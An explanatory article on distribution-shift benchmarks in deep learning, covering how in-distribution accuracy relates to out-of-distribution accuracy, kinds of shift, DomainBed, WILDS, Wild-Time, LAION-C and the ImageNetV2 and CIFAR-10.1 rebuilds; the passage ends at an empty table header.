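# Does Accuracy on One Distribution Predict Accuracy on Another? Distribution-Shift Benchmarks in Deep Learning

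## What does it mean for one accuracy to predict another?

A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data on which people later test or use it. Wildlife monitoring is a standard example. Ecologists leave camera traps, which take a photograph when something warm or moving passes, at fixed spots in forests and savannas. They train a classifier to identify the animals, using labelled photographs from their existing cameras. Then they want to use it on photographs from cameras in new locations, where the backgrounds, light and mix of animals are different.

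In *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) measured how a classifier's accuracy changes on photographs from new cameras. They trained the classifier on 129,809 photographs from 243 cameras, with 182 possible labels, including "empty". It was right on 75.7% of photographs that the same cameras took on other days, and on 71.6% of photographs from 48 cameras absent from the training set. The first figure is the in-distribution (ID) accuracy, which is accuracy on held-out data from the same distribution as the task's training data. The second is an out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, which is accuracy on the same task with data from a different distribution.

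The small loss of four points depends heavily on which photographs are tested and how the results are scored. On a different set of 32 new cameras, the same classifier scored only 62.7%, partly because fewer of those photographs were empty. ID accuracy also changed, to 82.5%, on a different set of days at the training cameras. Koh and colleagues also reported the macro F1 score, which accounts for both missed animals and false alarms for each species and gives rare species the same weight as common ones. It fell from 47.0 at the old cameras to 31.0 at the new ones.

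A gap in accuracy can also arise because one test set is harder than the other. Koh and colleagues give the example of a model that finds heads of wheat in photographs of fields. If wheat grows more densely in the test region, the task is harder there, and even a model trained on photographs from that region would score lower. In the camera case, they assigned cameras to the two sides at random, so the photographs should be about equally hard.

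### Kinds of shift

Let x be an input, such as a photograph, and y its label. A data distribution p(x, y) describes how often each pairing occurs. It can be factored as p(x) times p(y|x) or as p(y) times p(x|y). The usual names for shifts depend on which factor changes, and *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives formal definitions.

In covariate shift, the input distribution p(x) changes while the relation between inputs and labels, p(y|x), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. Contrast and brightness change, but the correct label for a pedestrian does not.

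In label shift, the label frequencies p(y) change while the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) gives the medical example of an infection that becomes rarer through prevention, while the patients who do have it look as they did before.

Concept shift is a change in p(y|x), the relation between input and label. Suppose a classifier sorts photographs of animals into native and invasive species. The grey squirrel is native to North America but listed as invasive in England and Wales, so the same photograph needs different labels in the two places.

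In subpopulation shift, the test data contain only groups that also appear in the training data, but in different proportions. Researchers often report accuracy on the group where the model does worst. A model that Koh and colleagues trained to detect toxic online comments had an average accuracy of 92.2%, but 56.0% on the worst of the groups they formed by demographic identity. When none of the test groups appear in the training data, as with the new cameras, the task is domain generalisation, which means training on one or more source domains to do well on an unseen one.

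Real shifts mix these types, so it can be hard to tell which one raises the error. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) compared camera locations within the American Southwest, so that the species stayed the same. The classifier's error was 19% at locations it had trained on and 41% at new ones. The overall mix of species was similar in both groups, so label shift probably does not explain the increase. The change in surroundings is a more likely cause.

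### Three senses of "predict"

The claim that ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy can mean that the two are equal, so that a model scoring 90% on the ID test also scores 90% on the OOD test. It can also mean that models keep their order, so that the better of two models on the first test is also the better on the second. That is enough for choosing a model, and *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) describes the relation as a heuristic that is useful for this purpose but fails on some benchmarks. Finally, it can mean that OOD accuracy is a fixed function of ID accuracy, which is the sense that *Data Curation Matters* (2025) spells out. Anyone who knows a model's ID score and the fitted line can then calculate its OOD score without running the second test.

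Three invented models show how these come apart.

| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| B | 90% | 75% | 15 points |
| C | 95% | 82.5% | 12.5 points |

None of the three models has the same accuracy on both distributions, but their ranking is the same on both. Multiplying each model's ID accuracy by 1.5 and subtracting 60 points also gives its accuracy on the shifted data. If this rule holds more generally, a fourth model with 85% ID accuracy should score 67.5% on the shifted data. Testing that forecast matters because some curve will pass through any three points. A rule is credible when it has few adjustable numbers and fits models that weren't used to choose them.

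The ranking can also hold when the rule fails. If model C had scored 76%, it would still rank first, but its forecast would be 6.5 points too high. A fixed function may also reverse the ranking. If the function is decreasing, models with higher ID accuracy have lower OOD accuracy, but ID accuracy still predicts OOD accuracy exactly.

### One point per model

To find out which sense holds for a given shift, researchers train many models on data from one distribution, varying the architecture, the amount of data, the random seed and so on. They score every model on two test sets, one from the training distribution and one from the shifted distribution. They then plot each model as a point, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical. This description follows *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021), a study of more than 3,000 models.

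A model that is equally accurate on both distributions lies on the diagonal. If the points rise steadily from left to right, the models rank in the same order on both distributions. If the points lie close to a single curve, a fixed function approximately relates one accuracy to the other. When they lie close to a rising straight line, after a change of scale explained below, the pattern is called accuracy on the line. A model's height above such a line is its effective robustness.

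Three statistics summarise the relationship between the two accuracies. Correlation, usually written r, measures how closely the points follow a straight line, from −1 for a perfect falling line to +1 for a perfect rising one. Rank correlation is the same calculation on the models' ranks instead of their accuracies, so it equals 1 whenever both tests put the models in the same order. R-squared is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the fitted line accounts for. It is one minus the ratio of the sum of squared errors from the line to the sum of squared deviations from the average OOD accuracy. For an ordinary straight-line fit, it equals r squared.

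None of the three statistics measures how far the line lies below the diagonal. All three equal 1 for models A, B and C, even though those models lose up to 20 points of accuracy. R-squared also depends on how widely the models' accuracies vary. Prediction errors of two points barely lower it when accuracies range from 20% to 95%, but can lower it sharply when every model scores between 93% and 95%.

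In a small wildlife study, *Three critical factors affecting automated image species recognition performance for camera traps*, Schneider, Greenberg and colleagues (2020) tested six networks on photographs from 36 locations in Alberta's parks. The networks scored between 91.0% and 95.6% at locations that also appeared in training, and between 63.5% and 68.7% at new locations. Every network lost between 27 and 29 percentage points, but the ranking stayed the same except that fifth and sixth place swapped. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores works out to 0.94, and R-squared to about 0.80.

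This evidence is only suggestive. Schneider and colleagues trained the networks afresh for each condition, so the two scores come from different trained models. Each network's score at new locations also varied by 5 to 7 points (one standard deviation) depending on which locations were chosen, about as much as the gap between the best and worst networks. Six data points in such a narrow range cannot establish a line, which is why the later studies trained hundreds of models whose quality varied widely.

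### The probit scale

A straight line in plain percentages can predict impossible accuracies. The rule for models A, B and C gives an OOD accuracy of 0% at 40% ID accuracy, and −15% at 30%. Accuracy can't go below 0% or above 100%, so any sloping trend must curve or stop before it passes those limits.

The usual remedy is the probit transform, the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. It turns an accuracy into the number z such that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z with probability equal to that accuracy. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84, 90% becomes 1.28 and 95% becomes 1.64. The five points from 90% to 95% cover 0.36 on the new scale, almost as much as the 0.44 covered by the ten points from 80% to 90%. This fits the sense that the last few points are hard to gain, since both steps halve the error.

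Now suppose that the shift subtracts 0.6 from every model's accuracy on this scale. Model A goes from 0.84 to 0.24, which converts back to about 60%. Model B goes from 1.28 to 0.68, or 75%, and model C from 1.64 to 1.04, or 85%. These results are close to those of the old rule, but the forecast for a model with 30% ID accuracy is now a possible value, 13%. The same subtraction lowers accuracy by 20, 15 and 10 points for the three models, so a gap that shrinks as models improve does not necessarily mean that better models are more robust to the shift. Miller and colleagues report that their trends were substantially straighter on the probit scale, or on the closely related logit scale, than in raw accuracy.

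### How the models come to differ

Most of the models in these plots come from empirical risk minimisation (ERM), ordinary training that minimises the average error on the training data and takes no special measure against shift. ERM will use any feature that lowers that error. Some of those features are spurious, meaning they predict the label in the training distribution but mislead in another. Beery and colleagues showed a commercial image recogniser a cow in a pasture, and it returned "cow" with 0.99 confidence. For cows on a beach, its top labels included water, seashore and, for one picture, mammal, but not cow. Fergus (2026) notes in *Standing on Open Shoulders* that models trained on camera-trap images are prone to the same error, because a fixed camera photographs the same background repeatedly.

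Developers pretrain many models, meaning they first train them on a large general dataset such as the labelled photographs of ImageNet. Fine-tuning continues the training on the task's own data. Zero-shot prediction skips fine-tuning and applies the pretrained model directly, for instance by matching a photograph against the names of candidate species.

How much this helps varies widely from site to site. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, ran BioCLIP 2, a model pretrained on biological images and text, zero-shot on 546 camera traps. Its accuracy was above 90% at 161 of them and between 50% and 80% at 162 others. Plain fine-tuning on each camera's past photographs often lowered accuracy on its later ones. Across 20 cameras, average accuracy fell from 75.8% to 53.2%, although a more careful recipe raised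 it to 82.2%.

Pretraining also makes the term "in-distribution" ambiguous, because the model has learned from data outside the task. Miller and colleagues use it to mean the task's own training distribution, and this has become the common usage. For a zero-shot model, which was trained on neither distribution in the comparison, "ID accuracy" therefore means little more than accuracy on the test set plotted on the horizontal axis.

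### What the classical bound allows

Theory had something to say about the two accuracies well before anyone drew these plots. The classical guarantee, as Miller and colleagues write it, is

|ID accuracy − OOD accuracy| ≤ d(D, D′)

where D and D′ are the two distributions and d is a distance between them. With total variation distance the proof takes a few lines. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ give to any one set of cases (some texts double it). The cases that a model gets right form such a set, and the model's accuracy is the probability of that set. So the two accuracies cannot differ by more than d.

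This distance is hard to use because, as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes, it cannot be estimated from finite samples for arbitrary distributions. It also ignores which classifiers are under consideration, which makes the bound very loose. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues developed the best-known refinement in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2009). In the form given by *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the error on the new distribution is at most the sum of three terms: the error on the old one, a discrepancy between the two sets of inputs, and the error that remains for the best single classifier serving both. The discrepancy counts only differences that matter to classifiers of the chosen family, and it can be estimated from unlabelled data by testing how well a classifier can tell old inputs from new. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept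 Shifts* (2026) extends the approach to noisy labels.

None of these bounds implies a linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy. If d = 0.3, a model with 90% ID accuracy can score anything from 60% to 100% on the new distribution. Models A, B and C all fit inside the band, but so would three models with the same ID accuracies as A, B and C and OOD accuracies of 95%, 80% and 70%, which reverse the order. The distance is the same for every model, and it limits how far points can be from the diagonal without determining where they fall within that limit. The bound makes OOD accuracy predictable only when d is tiny, because the two accuracies must then be nearly equal. Miller and colleagues stress that in the linear trends they found, OOD accuracy is far from ID accuracy but still predictable from it.

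No general theorem could close this gap using the training distribution alone. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes pairs of problems that have identical training data but different correct answers on the new inputs, so no method that uses only the training data can guarantee low error on both. If real models fall on a line, the reason must be the particular shifts that researchers have tested or something those models have in common.

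## What do the distribution-shift benchmarks contain?

Distribution-shift benchmarks differ in what they change and where the changed data comes from. A synthetic shift alters existing examples, such as by adding noise to photographs. A natural shift uses unmodified data collected under different conditions, such as in another hospital or a later year. Robustness to one kind does not guarantee robustness to the other. Koh and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models were robust to corrupted images but not to a change of dataset.

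### Test sets for ImageNet classifiers

ImageNet's training set holds about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Trained ImageNet classifiers are widely available, so researchers can compare many models on a new test set with the same labels without training any. Some new sets, such as ImageNetV2 and, for the smaller CIFAR-10 dataset, CIFAR-10.1, repeat the original collection procedure as closely as possible. Five others deliberately differ from the original dataset in some way.

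ObjectNet contains photographs that crowd workers took with controlled backgrounds, object rotations and camera viewpoints, according to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021). Having learned the usual places and poses of objects therefore helps a classifier less on ObjectNet.

ImageNet-A contains photographs that ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network, misclassified. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) collected them by downloading photographs from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, then deleting every one that the network classified correctly or for which it gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained. The finished set has 7,500 images in 200 classes.

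ImageNet-A's photographs are unmodified, so the shift counts as natural, but the dataset includes only images that ResNet-50 misclassified. ResNet-50 therefore scores close to zero by construction. The images also reliably fool models that had no part in the selection, so those models score poorly too. A low score on ImageNet-A reflects this filter as well as any difference between its photographs and ImageNet's.

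ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch change the style of the images. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) introduced ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. The collectors searched Flickr for phrases such as "lighthouse cartoon" and had annotators pick out the true matches. They chose classes partly by convenience, because renditions of strawberries are easier to find than those of radiators, and few annotators could tell a drawn Norwich terrier from a Norfolk terrier. Choosing among 200 classes is easier than choosing among 1,000, so a fair comparison uses the same 200 classes on ordinary photographs. ImageNet-Sketch consists of black-and-white sketches.

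ImageNet-C is the synthetic benchmark in the group. It consists of ImageNet validation photographs altered with 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts. Each type is applied at five levels of severity, so one photograph yields 75 test images. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) counts 19 types because the set also has four extra ones. ImageNet-C is convenient for experiments because the correct labels are known in advance and researchers can control the severity.

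### DomainBed

The ImageNet variants supply only test data. Research on domain generalisation also needs training data from several domains, so that an algorithm can learn what stays the same across them. By 2020 dozens of such algorithms had appeared, but researchers had tested them with different networks, data splits and tuning, so the published scores were hard to compare. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common testbed, DomainBed, and compared nine algorithms on it under equal conditions.

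DomainBed has seven image datasets. The domains in PACS are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. VLCS combines four older photograph collections. Office-Home and DomainNet, like PACS, vary the style of the images, and DomainNet's six domains range from photographs to quick line drawings. Terra Incognita uses the camera-trap images of Beery and colleagues, with each location as a domain. The last two datasets are synthetic. Rotated MNIST rotates handwritten digits by different angles, and Colored MNIST colours them.

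The protocol trains on all domains but one and measures accuracy on the one held out. It repeats this with each domain held out in turn and averages the results. For every algorithm and held-out domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random settings of the hyperparameters, which are values, such as the learning rate, that a researcher fixes before training. They ran the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in all.

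ERM simply pools the training domains. Its rivals use the domain labels in various ways:

- Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features on which the same linear classifier is best in every domain.
- CORAL makes the means and covariances of the features match across domains.
- Group DRO gives more weight to domains where the error is larger.

None of these algorithms did much better than ERM, which averaged 67.0% across the seven datasets. The best, CORAL, averaged 67.2%, and the worst, Group DRO, averaged 65.5%. The ERM runs also beat the best published averages on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compare them, including PACS (85.7% against 84.5%) and Office-Home (67.5% against 65.5%).

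They suspect that ERM did so well because they used a larger network (ResNet-50), stronger data augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes during training) and careful tuning. These are the standard ways to raise ID accuracy, and here they raised OOD accuracy as well. The rival algorithms in earlier papers might also have benefited from them, so the result does not refute those papers, but it does suggest that much of the apparent progress came from weak baselines.

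### Choosing a model without test labels

Researchers have to pick one of the 20 hyperparameter settings. In ordinary machine learning, they choose the model that does best on held-out validation data from the same distribution as the test data. In domain generalisation no such data exist, because the test domain is supposed to be unseen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways around this problem.

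Training-domain validation holds out a fifth of the data from each training domain, pools the held-out data and picks the model with the highest accuracy on it. This selects models by ID accuracy, so it works only as well as ID accuracy ranks models for the new domain. Leave-one-domain-out validation simulates the shift by holding out each training domain in turn. It finds the settings that do best on the held-out domains, then retrains with those settings on all the training domains. Test-domain validation, also called oracle selection, uses labelled examples from the test domain. ERM's average accuracy was 67.0% with the first method, 63.8% with the second and 68.9% with the third.

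Oracle selection uses information about the test domain that a real user would not have. With unlimited access to that domain, a researcher could train on it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed only one evaluation on it per hyperparameter setting, at the end of training, and still do not regard the results as a valid benchmark.

In Colored MNIST, accuracy can depend heavily on which domain is used for testing. The task is to tell low digits from high ones, but a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so a classifier that uses only the digit's shape can be right at most 75% of the time. Colour agrees with the label for 90% of images in one domain, 80% in another and 10% in the third. A classifier trained on the first two domains does best on them by using colour alone, which makes it right about 85% of the time. On the third domain, the same classifier is right only 10% of the time.

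With training-domain validation, ERM scored 10.0% on that third domain and IRM 10.1%. With oracle selection, ERM scored 30.0% and IRM 65.2%. The IRM runs had evidently produced models that relied mostly on shape, but these were less accurate on the training domains, so training-domain validation did not select them. Oracle selection also raised IRM's overall average from 66.0% to 69.2%, slightly above ERM's, and Colored MNIST accounts for 2.6 of those 3.2 points.

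A paper that reports oracle results for its own method and ordinary results for its rivals can therefore show a gain that comes from the test labels. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) measures the possible leak as the difference in test accuracy between oracle and ordinary selection. The leak shrank when the evaluation used several test domains at once, because settings that happen to suit all of them are harder to find.

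### WILDS

Few people need a classifier that learns from photographs and then recognises cartoons. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves remark that anyone with that problem would do better to label a few cartoons. Koh and colleagues therefore worked with specialists in each field to assemble shifts that occur in practice. Besides the camera traps, the ten WILDS datasets include these:

- In Camelyon17, a model looks for tumours in small patches of lymph-node tissue. The slides come from five hospitals, which stain and scan them differently, and the test hospital is absent from training.
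- In FMoW, a model assigns satellite images to 62 types of building or land use. It trains on images from before 2013 and faces images from 2016 onwards.
- In CivilComments, a model flags toxic online comments, some of which mention one of eight demographic identities.

The other tasks are molecular screening, cell microscopy, wheat detection, poverty mapping, product reviews and code completion. Separate suites cover tabular data.

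The score depends on what matters in the application. For tissue slides, it is average accuracy on the new hospital. For satellite images, it is accuracy in the worst of five world regions, because a good average can hide poor results where data are scarce. One model correctly classified 55.3% of test images from the Americas but 32.8% of those from Africa. For comments, the score is the lowest accuracy among groups defined by the identity mentioned and whether the comment is toxic.

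Koh and colleagues chose hyperparameters with a separate OOD validation set. For the camera traps, its images come from cameras that appear in neither the training nor the test set, and for the satellite images, they come from the years 2013 to 2015. This method needs labels from outside the training domains but none from the test domains, so it falls between DomainBed's training-domain selection and its oracle selection.

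To measure how much a shift hurts performance, they kept the test set fixed where possible. They trained a second model on data from both distributions and compared the two models on the shifted test set, so a harder test can't explain the gap. The first figure in such a comparison is the second model's accuracy on the shifted test set. It differs from the ID accuracy defined earlier, which is the original model's accuracy on a different test set. Of the four examples in the table, only code completion uses ordinary ID accuracy.

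| Task | Score | Without the shift | With the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land use in later years (FMoW) | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Cell images from new experimental batches (RxRx1) | Average accuracy | 39.8% | 29.9% |
| Poverty mapping in new countries (PovertyMap) | Correlation with surveyed wealth, urban or rural, whichever is lower | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Code completion in new repositories (Py150) | Accuracy on method and class names | 75.4% | 67.9% |

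Such gaps are not typical of real shifts, because Koh and colleagues accepted a dataset only if its shift caused a substantial drop in performance. They rejected several datasets whose shifts did not, including driving scenes from new locations and restaurant reviews by new users.

Algorithms designed for distribution shift did no better here than on DomainBed. On satellite images, CORAL, IRM and Group DRO scored between 30.0% and 31.7%, while ERM scored 32.3%. On camera traps, the macro F1 scores were 32.8 for CORAL, 31.0 for ERM and only 15.1 for IRM. The exception was CivilComments, where Group DRO raised the worst-group score from 56.0% to 70.0%. CivilComments tests a subpopulation shift, so the neglected groups were already in the training data and Group DRO could give them more weight, which isn't possible when the test domain is new.

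### Wild-Time

Time is one of the changes in WILDS. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) collects five datasets in which time is the main change: American school yearbook portraits from 1930 to 2013, satellite images, hospital records, news headlines and titles of research papers. The hospital records are used for two tasks, predicting death in hospital and predicting readmission within 15 days, so the benchmark has six tasks.

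The main protocol trains on everything before a cut-off date and tests on everything after it. For the yearbooks, where the task is to identify the student's gender, the cut-off is 1970, and hairstyles and dress change a good deal afterwards. Yao and colleagues report the average score over the later periods and the score in the worst one. A second protocol simulates regular model updates and tests the model on the next few periods after each update.

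Domain-generalisation algorithms need data divided into domains, but time is continuous, so Yao and colleagues slid a fixed-length window along the timeline and treated each window as a domain. They tested 13 existing approaches, some from domain generalisation and others from continual learning, which tries to learn from new data without forgetting the old. Performance fell by 20% on average from the training period to the later one, and the invariance, continual-learning and self-supervised methods showed no substantial improvement over ERM. Like WILDS, the benchmark includes only datasets with a large performance drop.

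| Suite | What shifts | Task | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | Background, rotation, viewpoint | Object recognition | Average accuracy |
| ImageNet-A | Selection of images that ResNet-50 got wrong | Object recognition | Average accuracy |
| ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch | Artistic style | Object recognition | Average accuracy |
| ImageNet-C | Noise, blur, weather, digital artefacts | Object recognition | Average over corruptions and severities |
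| DomainBed | Style, source, camera location, digit colour or angle | Image classification | Average over held-out domains |
| WILDS | Hospital, camera, region, year, user and others | Ten applied tasks | Average or worst group, depending on the dataset |
| Wild-Time | Date | Six tasks on images, records and text | Average and worst period |

### Has anything beaten ERM since?

Newer algorithms do slightly better than ERM on DomainBed. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists results for ResNet-50 on four DomainBed datasets, where ERM averages 59.8% accuracy and the best algorithm, SAGM, averages 61.9%. SAGM looks for solutions whose error changes little when the network's weights change slightly. But ERM also averages 61.9% with a small vision transformer in place of ResNet-50, so changing the network helped as much as switching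 to SAGM. Improving how the network is trained can help even more. *ERM++* (2023) keeps the ERM objective but refines the training procedure, and reports a 15% gain over ordinary ERM with vision transformers.

The pattern extends beyond photographs. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) tested models that infer what people are doing from their phones' motion sensors. No alternative objective significantly outperformed ERM in either test setting, and several did significantly worse in one.

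*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine inputs such as video, sound and text. It concludes that specialised methods improve only marginally on ERM, though its results are somewhat more favourable to those methods than that suggests. In diagnosing motor faults from vibration and sound, the method MOOSA averaged 78.2% and ERM 69.9%. But the gains do not carry over between tasks. MOOSA's lead was only one point on sentiment analysis, and MBCD, one of the strongest methods for recognising actions in video, came last on motor faults, so a practitioner with a new task would not know which method to pick.

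Large pretrained models have made a bigger difference. OpenAI trained CLIP, released in 2021, on hundreds of millions of captioned web images to give an image and its caption similar internal representations. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned an open version of CLIP on DomainBed's five natural datasets. They also grouped the test images by how closely CLIP matched each one to its correct label before fine-tuning.

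| Method | All images | Well matched in pretraining | Poorly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 71.5% | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| ERM | 65.5% | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CORAL | 65.0% | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| CLIPood | 78.1% | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Training that includes the test domain | 86.8% | 91.0% | 75.8% |

ERM is a weak baseline here, since it does worse than CLIP without fine-tuning. CLIPood beats ERM by more than 12 points, and it keeps the fine-tuned model close to the original CLIP in both weights and outputs. CORAL, which tries to make features the same in every domain, is no better than ERM. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) suggests this is because forcing a pretrained model to ignore domains may erase useful features it had already learned. The winning methods therefore seem to succeed by preserving what the model learned in pretraining, and they still have much room to improve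 on the images that CLIP matched poorly.

Two features of the experiment weaken that interpretation a little. Teterwak and colleagues used the hyperparameters that each method's inventors recommended, without a new search, so ERM was not tuned as carefully as in the original DomainBed study. The poorly matched images are also harder in themselves, as the lower score on them in the last row shows. But difficulty alone does not explain the difference, because CLIPood trails the last row by about 19 points on the poorly matched images and by only 6 on the others.

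Some of the datasets are now more useful than others. PACS is nearly solved. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports 98.6% accuracy for a linear classifier trained with ERM on the features of a larger CLIP model. Terra Incognita is still difficult, and *Generalizing vision-language models to novel domains* (2025) reports that even fully fine-tuned models reach only about 60% on it.

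CLIP's zero-shot accuracy is also low on WILDS, as *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2025) notes. It reports that an existing method that adapts CLIP to each new domain scored 37.8% on satellite images, against 32.3% for the original ERM model. On camera traps, the method scored slightly lower than ERM, 30.1 against 31.0. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports substantial gains over zero-shot CLIP from fine-tuning on both datasets. Methods may also fail to transfer between networks. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026), which proposes a rival method, finds that specialised methods perform worse on kinds of network they weren't designed for.

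### When the training set is the web

Scores on the ImageNet variants have risen steeply. *DINOv3* (2025), which presents a model trained on images without captions, reports gains over its predecessor of 10 points on ImageNet-R, 6 on ImageNet-Sketch and 13 on ObjectNet. Such gains could mean that models now generalise better to unfamiliar images, or that they have trained on similar images. Sketches and cartoons are rare in ImageNet, so ImageNet-R is clearly OOD for an ImageNet classifier, but it may not be for a model trained on images from the web, where sketches and cartoons are common.

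Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tested the second explanation on LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images. Earlier work had found that CLIP still did well after near-copies of the test images were removed from such data, but millions of other drawings and paintings remained in the training set. Mayilvahanan and colleagues set out to remove all such images. They labelled thousands of images by hand as photographs or renditions, trained a classifier on those labels and applied it to a version of the collection without duplicates. At least 7.9% of the images, about 16 million, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% in ImageNet.

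They then trained one CLIP model from scratch on 57 million images that the classifier had confidently marked as natural, and another on 57 million images drawn at random from the same collection. On test sets cleaned in the same way, the two models scored similarly on natural images (39.7% and 37.0%), but on renditions the model trained only on natural images scored 17.8% and the other 39.6%. Replacing 13 million of the natural images with renditions raised the first model's score on renditions to 40.8%.

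This is strong evidence because the training sets were the same size and the models had the same design. More than half of CLIP's accuracy on renditions depended on having renditions in its training set. So for a web-trained model, a score on ImageNet-R is closer to an ID accuracy than the benchmark's name suggests. However, the experiment covers only one kind of shift, and its training sets were much smaller than the largest in use.

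ImageNet-C has the same weakness, since blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures are common online. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses distortions so artificial that they should rarely occur even on the web. One rebuilds the image as a mosaic of small, unrelated pictures of similar colour. Others cut the image into bent vertical lines, shift strips sideways with false colours, cover it with geometric shapes or with stickers made from other images, or change its brightness in a checkerboard pattern. Each of the six distortions has five levels of intensity. The test uses 16 broad classes, such as bird, boat and chair, with 273 photographs per class, which makes about 131,000 distorted images.

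Li and colleagues give three reasons to think that LAION-C is further from web data than ImageNet-C is. First, they easily found images in LAION that resemble ImageNet-C's corruptions. Second, LAION-C is about 70 from LAION on a standard measure of distance between image collections, while ImageNet-C is about 40. Third, models score lower on LAION-C, and their scores vary more from model to model. The third reason is the weakest, because a test can be hard without being unfamiliar, and Li and colleagues made the strongest distortions so severe that either people or a standard vision model could only guess.

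They also tested 19 people in a laboratory. The best models and the best people performed about equally well on the mosaics, vertical lines and shifted strips, but the best models did far better on the other three distortions. If these distortions were absent from training, web-trained models have learned something that carries over to strange images, which qualifies the less encouraging result for renditions.

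To check that the distorted images still held enough information to be recognised, Li and colleagues fine-tuned one large model on training images with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers. They ask others not to train on LAION-C except for analysis, because the benchmark is no longer out-of-distribution for a model that has seen these distortions.

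## What happened when researchers rebuilt well-known test sets?

By 2019 researchers had spent about ten years trying to raise scores on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images. A test set gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy only if it plays no part in building the model, but in practice researchers test a model, adjust it and keep the changes that raise its score. Some of those changes may help only on those images. Scores would then rise faster than accuracy on new images from the same distribution, a problem called adaptive overfitting. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes such tuning as common practice and a possible source of differences between published methods.

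Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) looked for adaptive overfitting in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by collecting new test images in the same way as the old ones. Nobody could have tuned a model to the new images, because they had not been in a test set before.

### Collecting the new images

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, such as frog and truck, and its images are 32 pixels square. They come from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures that search engines returned for about 75,000 nouns. Recht and colleagues drew new images from the same collection, matching the original mix of nouns within each class. Paid students had labelled the original images, so two graduate students on the team labelled the new ones using the original instructions. The new set, CIFAR-10.1, has 2,000 images. Miller and colleagues describe a second rebuild, CIFAR-10.2, which used different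 annotators.

To build ImageNetV2, the team searched Flickr for pictures uploaded around the same time as the originals. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker saw a grid of 48 pictures with the definition of a class and selected the pictures that belonged to it. The share of workers who select a picture is its selection frequency. A low frequency suggests the picture is confusing or wrongly labelled.

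The grids also included some original ImageNet pictures, so the team could estimate selection frequencies for both the old and new pictures. For each class, they drew ten new pictures with roughly the same spread of selection frequencies as the originals. For instance, if 40% of the original goldfish pictures had selection frequencies between 0.6 and 0.8, so did four of the ten new ones. They also checked the labels by hand. The new set has 10,000 images.

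### Three possible causes of a drop

Let S be the original test set, D the distribution it came from, and S′ and D′ the new test set and its distribution. If A stands for a model's accuracy, its drop splits into three parts:

A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)]

The first part of the drop in accuracy is the adaptivity gap, the amount by which tuning to the original images has inflated the score. The second is the distribution gap, which arises if the new collection process yields systematically different images. The third is the generalisation gap, which comes from chance in sampling the new images. With 10,000 images, a 95% confidence interval for accuracy extends at most one point either way, so chance in sampling can't explain a drop of ten points.

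Researchers cannot separate the other two gaps using a single model's scores, because nobody can measure A(D) or A(D′) exactly. Comparing many models helps because recent ones build on years of tuning by earlier researchers. If that tuning caused the drop in accuracy, recent models should have the largest adaptivity gaps.

### Lower scores in almost the same order

Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy dropped by about 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and about 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues equate the ImageNet drop with five years of progress. The table shows some of the models they tested. Random features and Fisher vectors predate the rise of deep networks. The last column gives the drop on the probit scale, calculated from the accuracies.

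| Dataset | Model | Original test | New test | Loss in points | Loss in probits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
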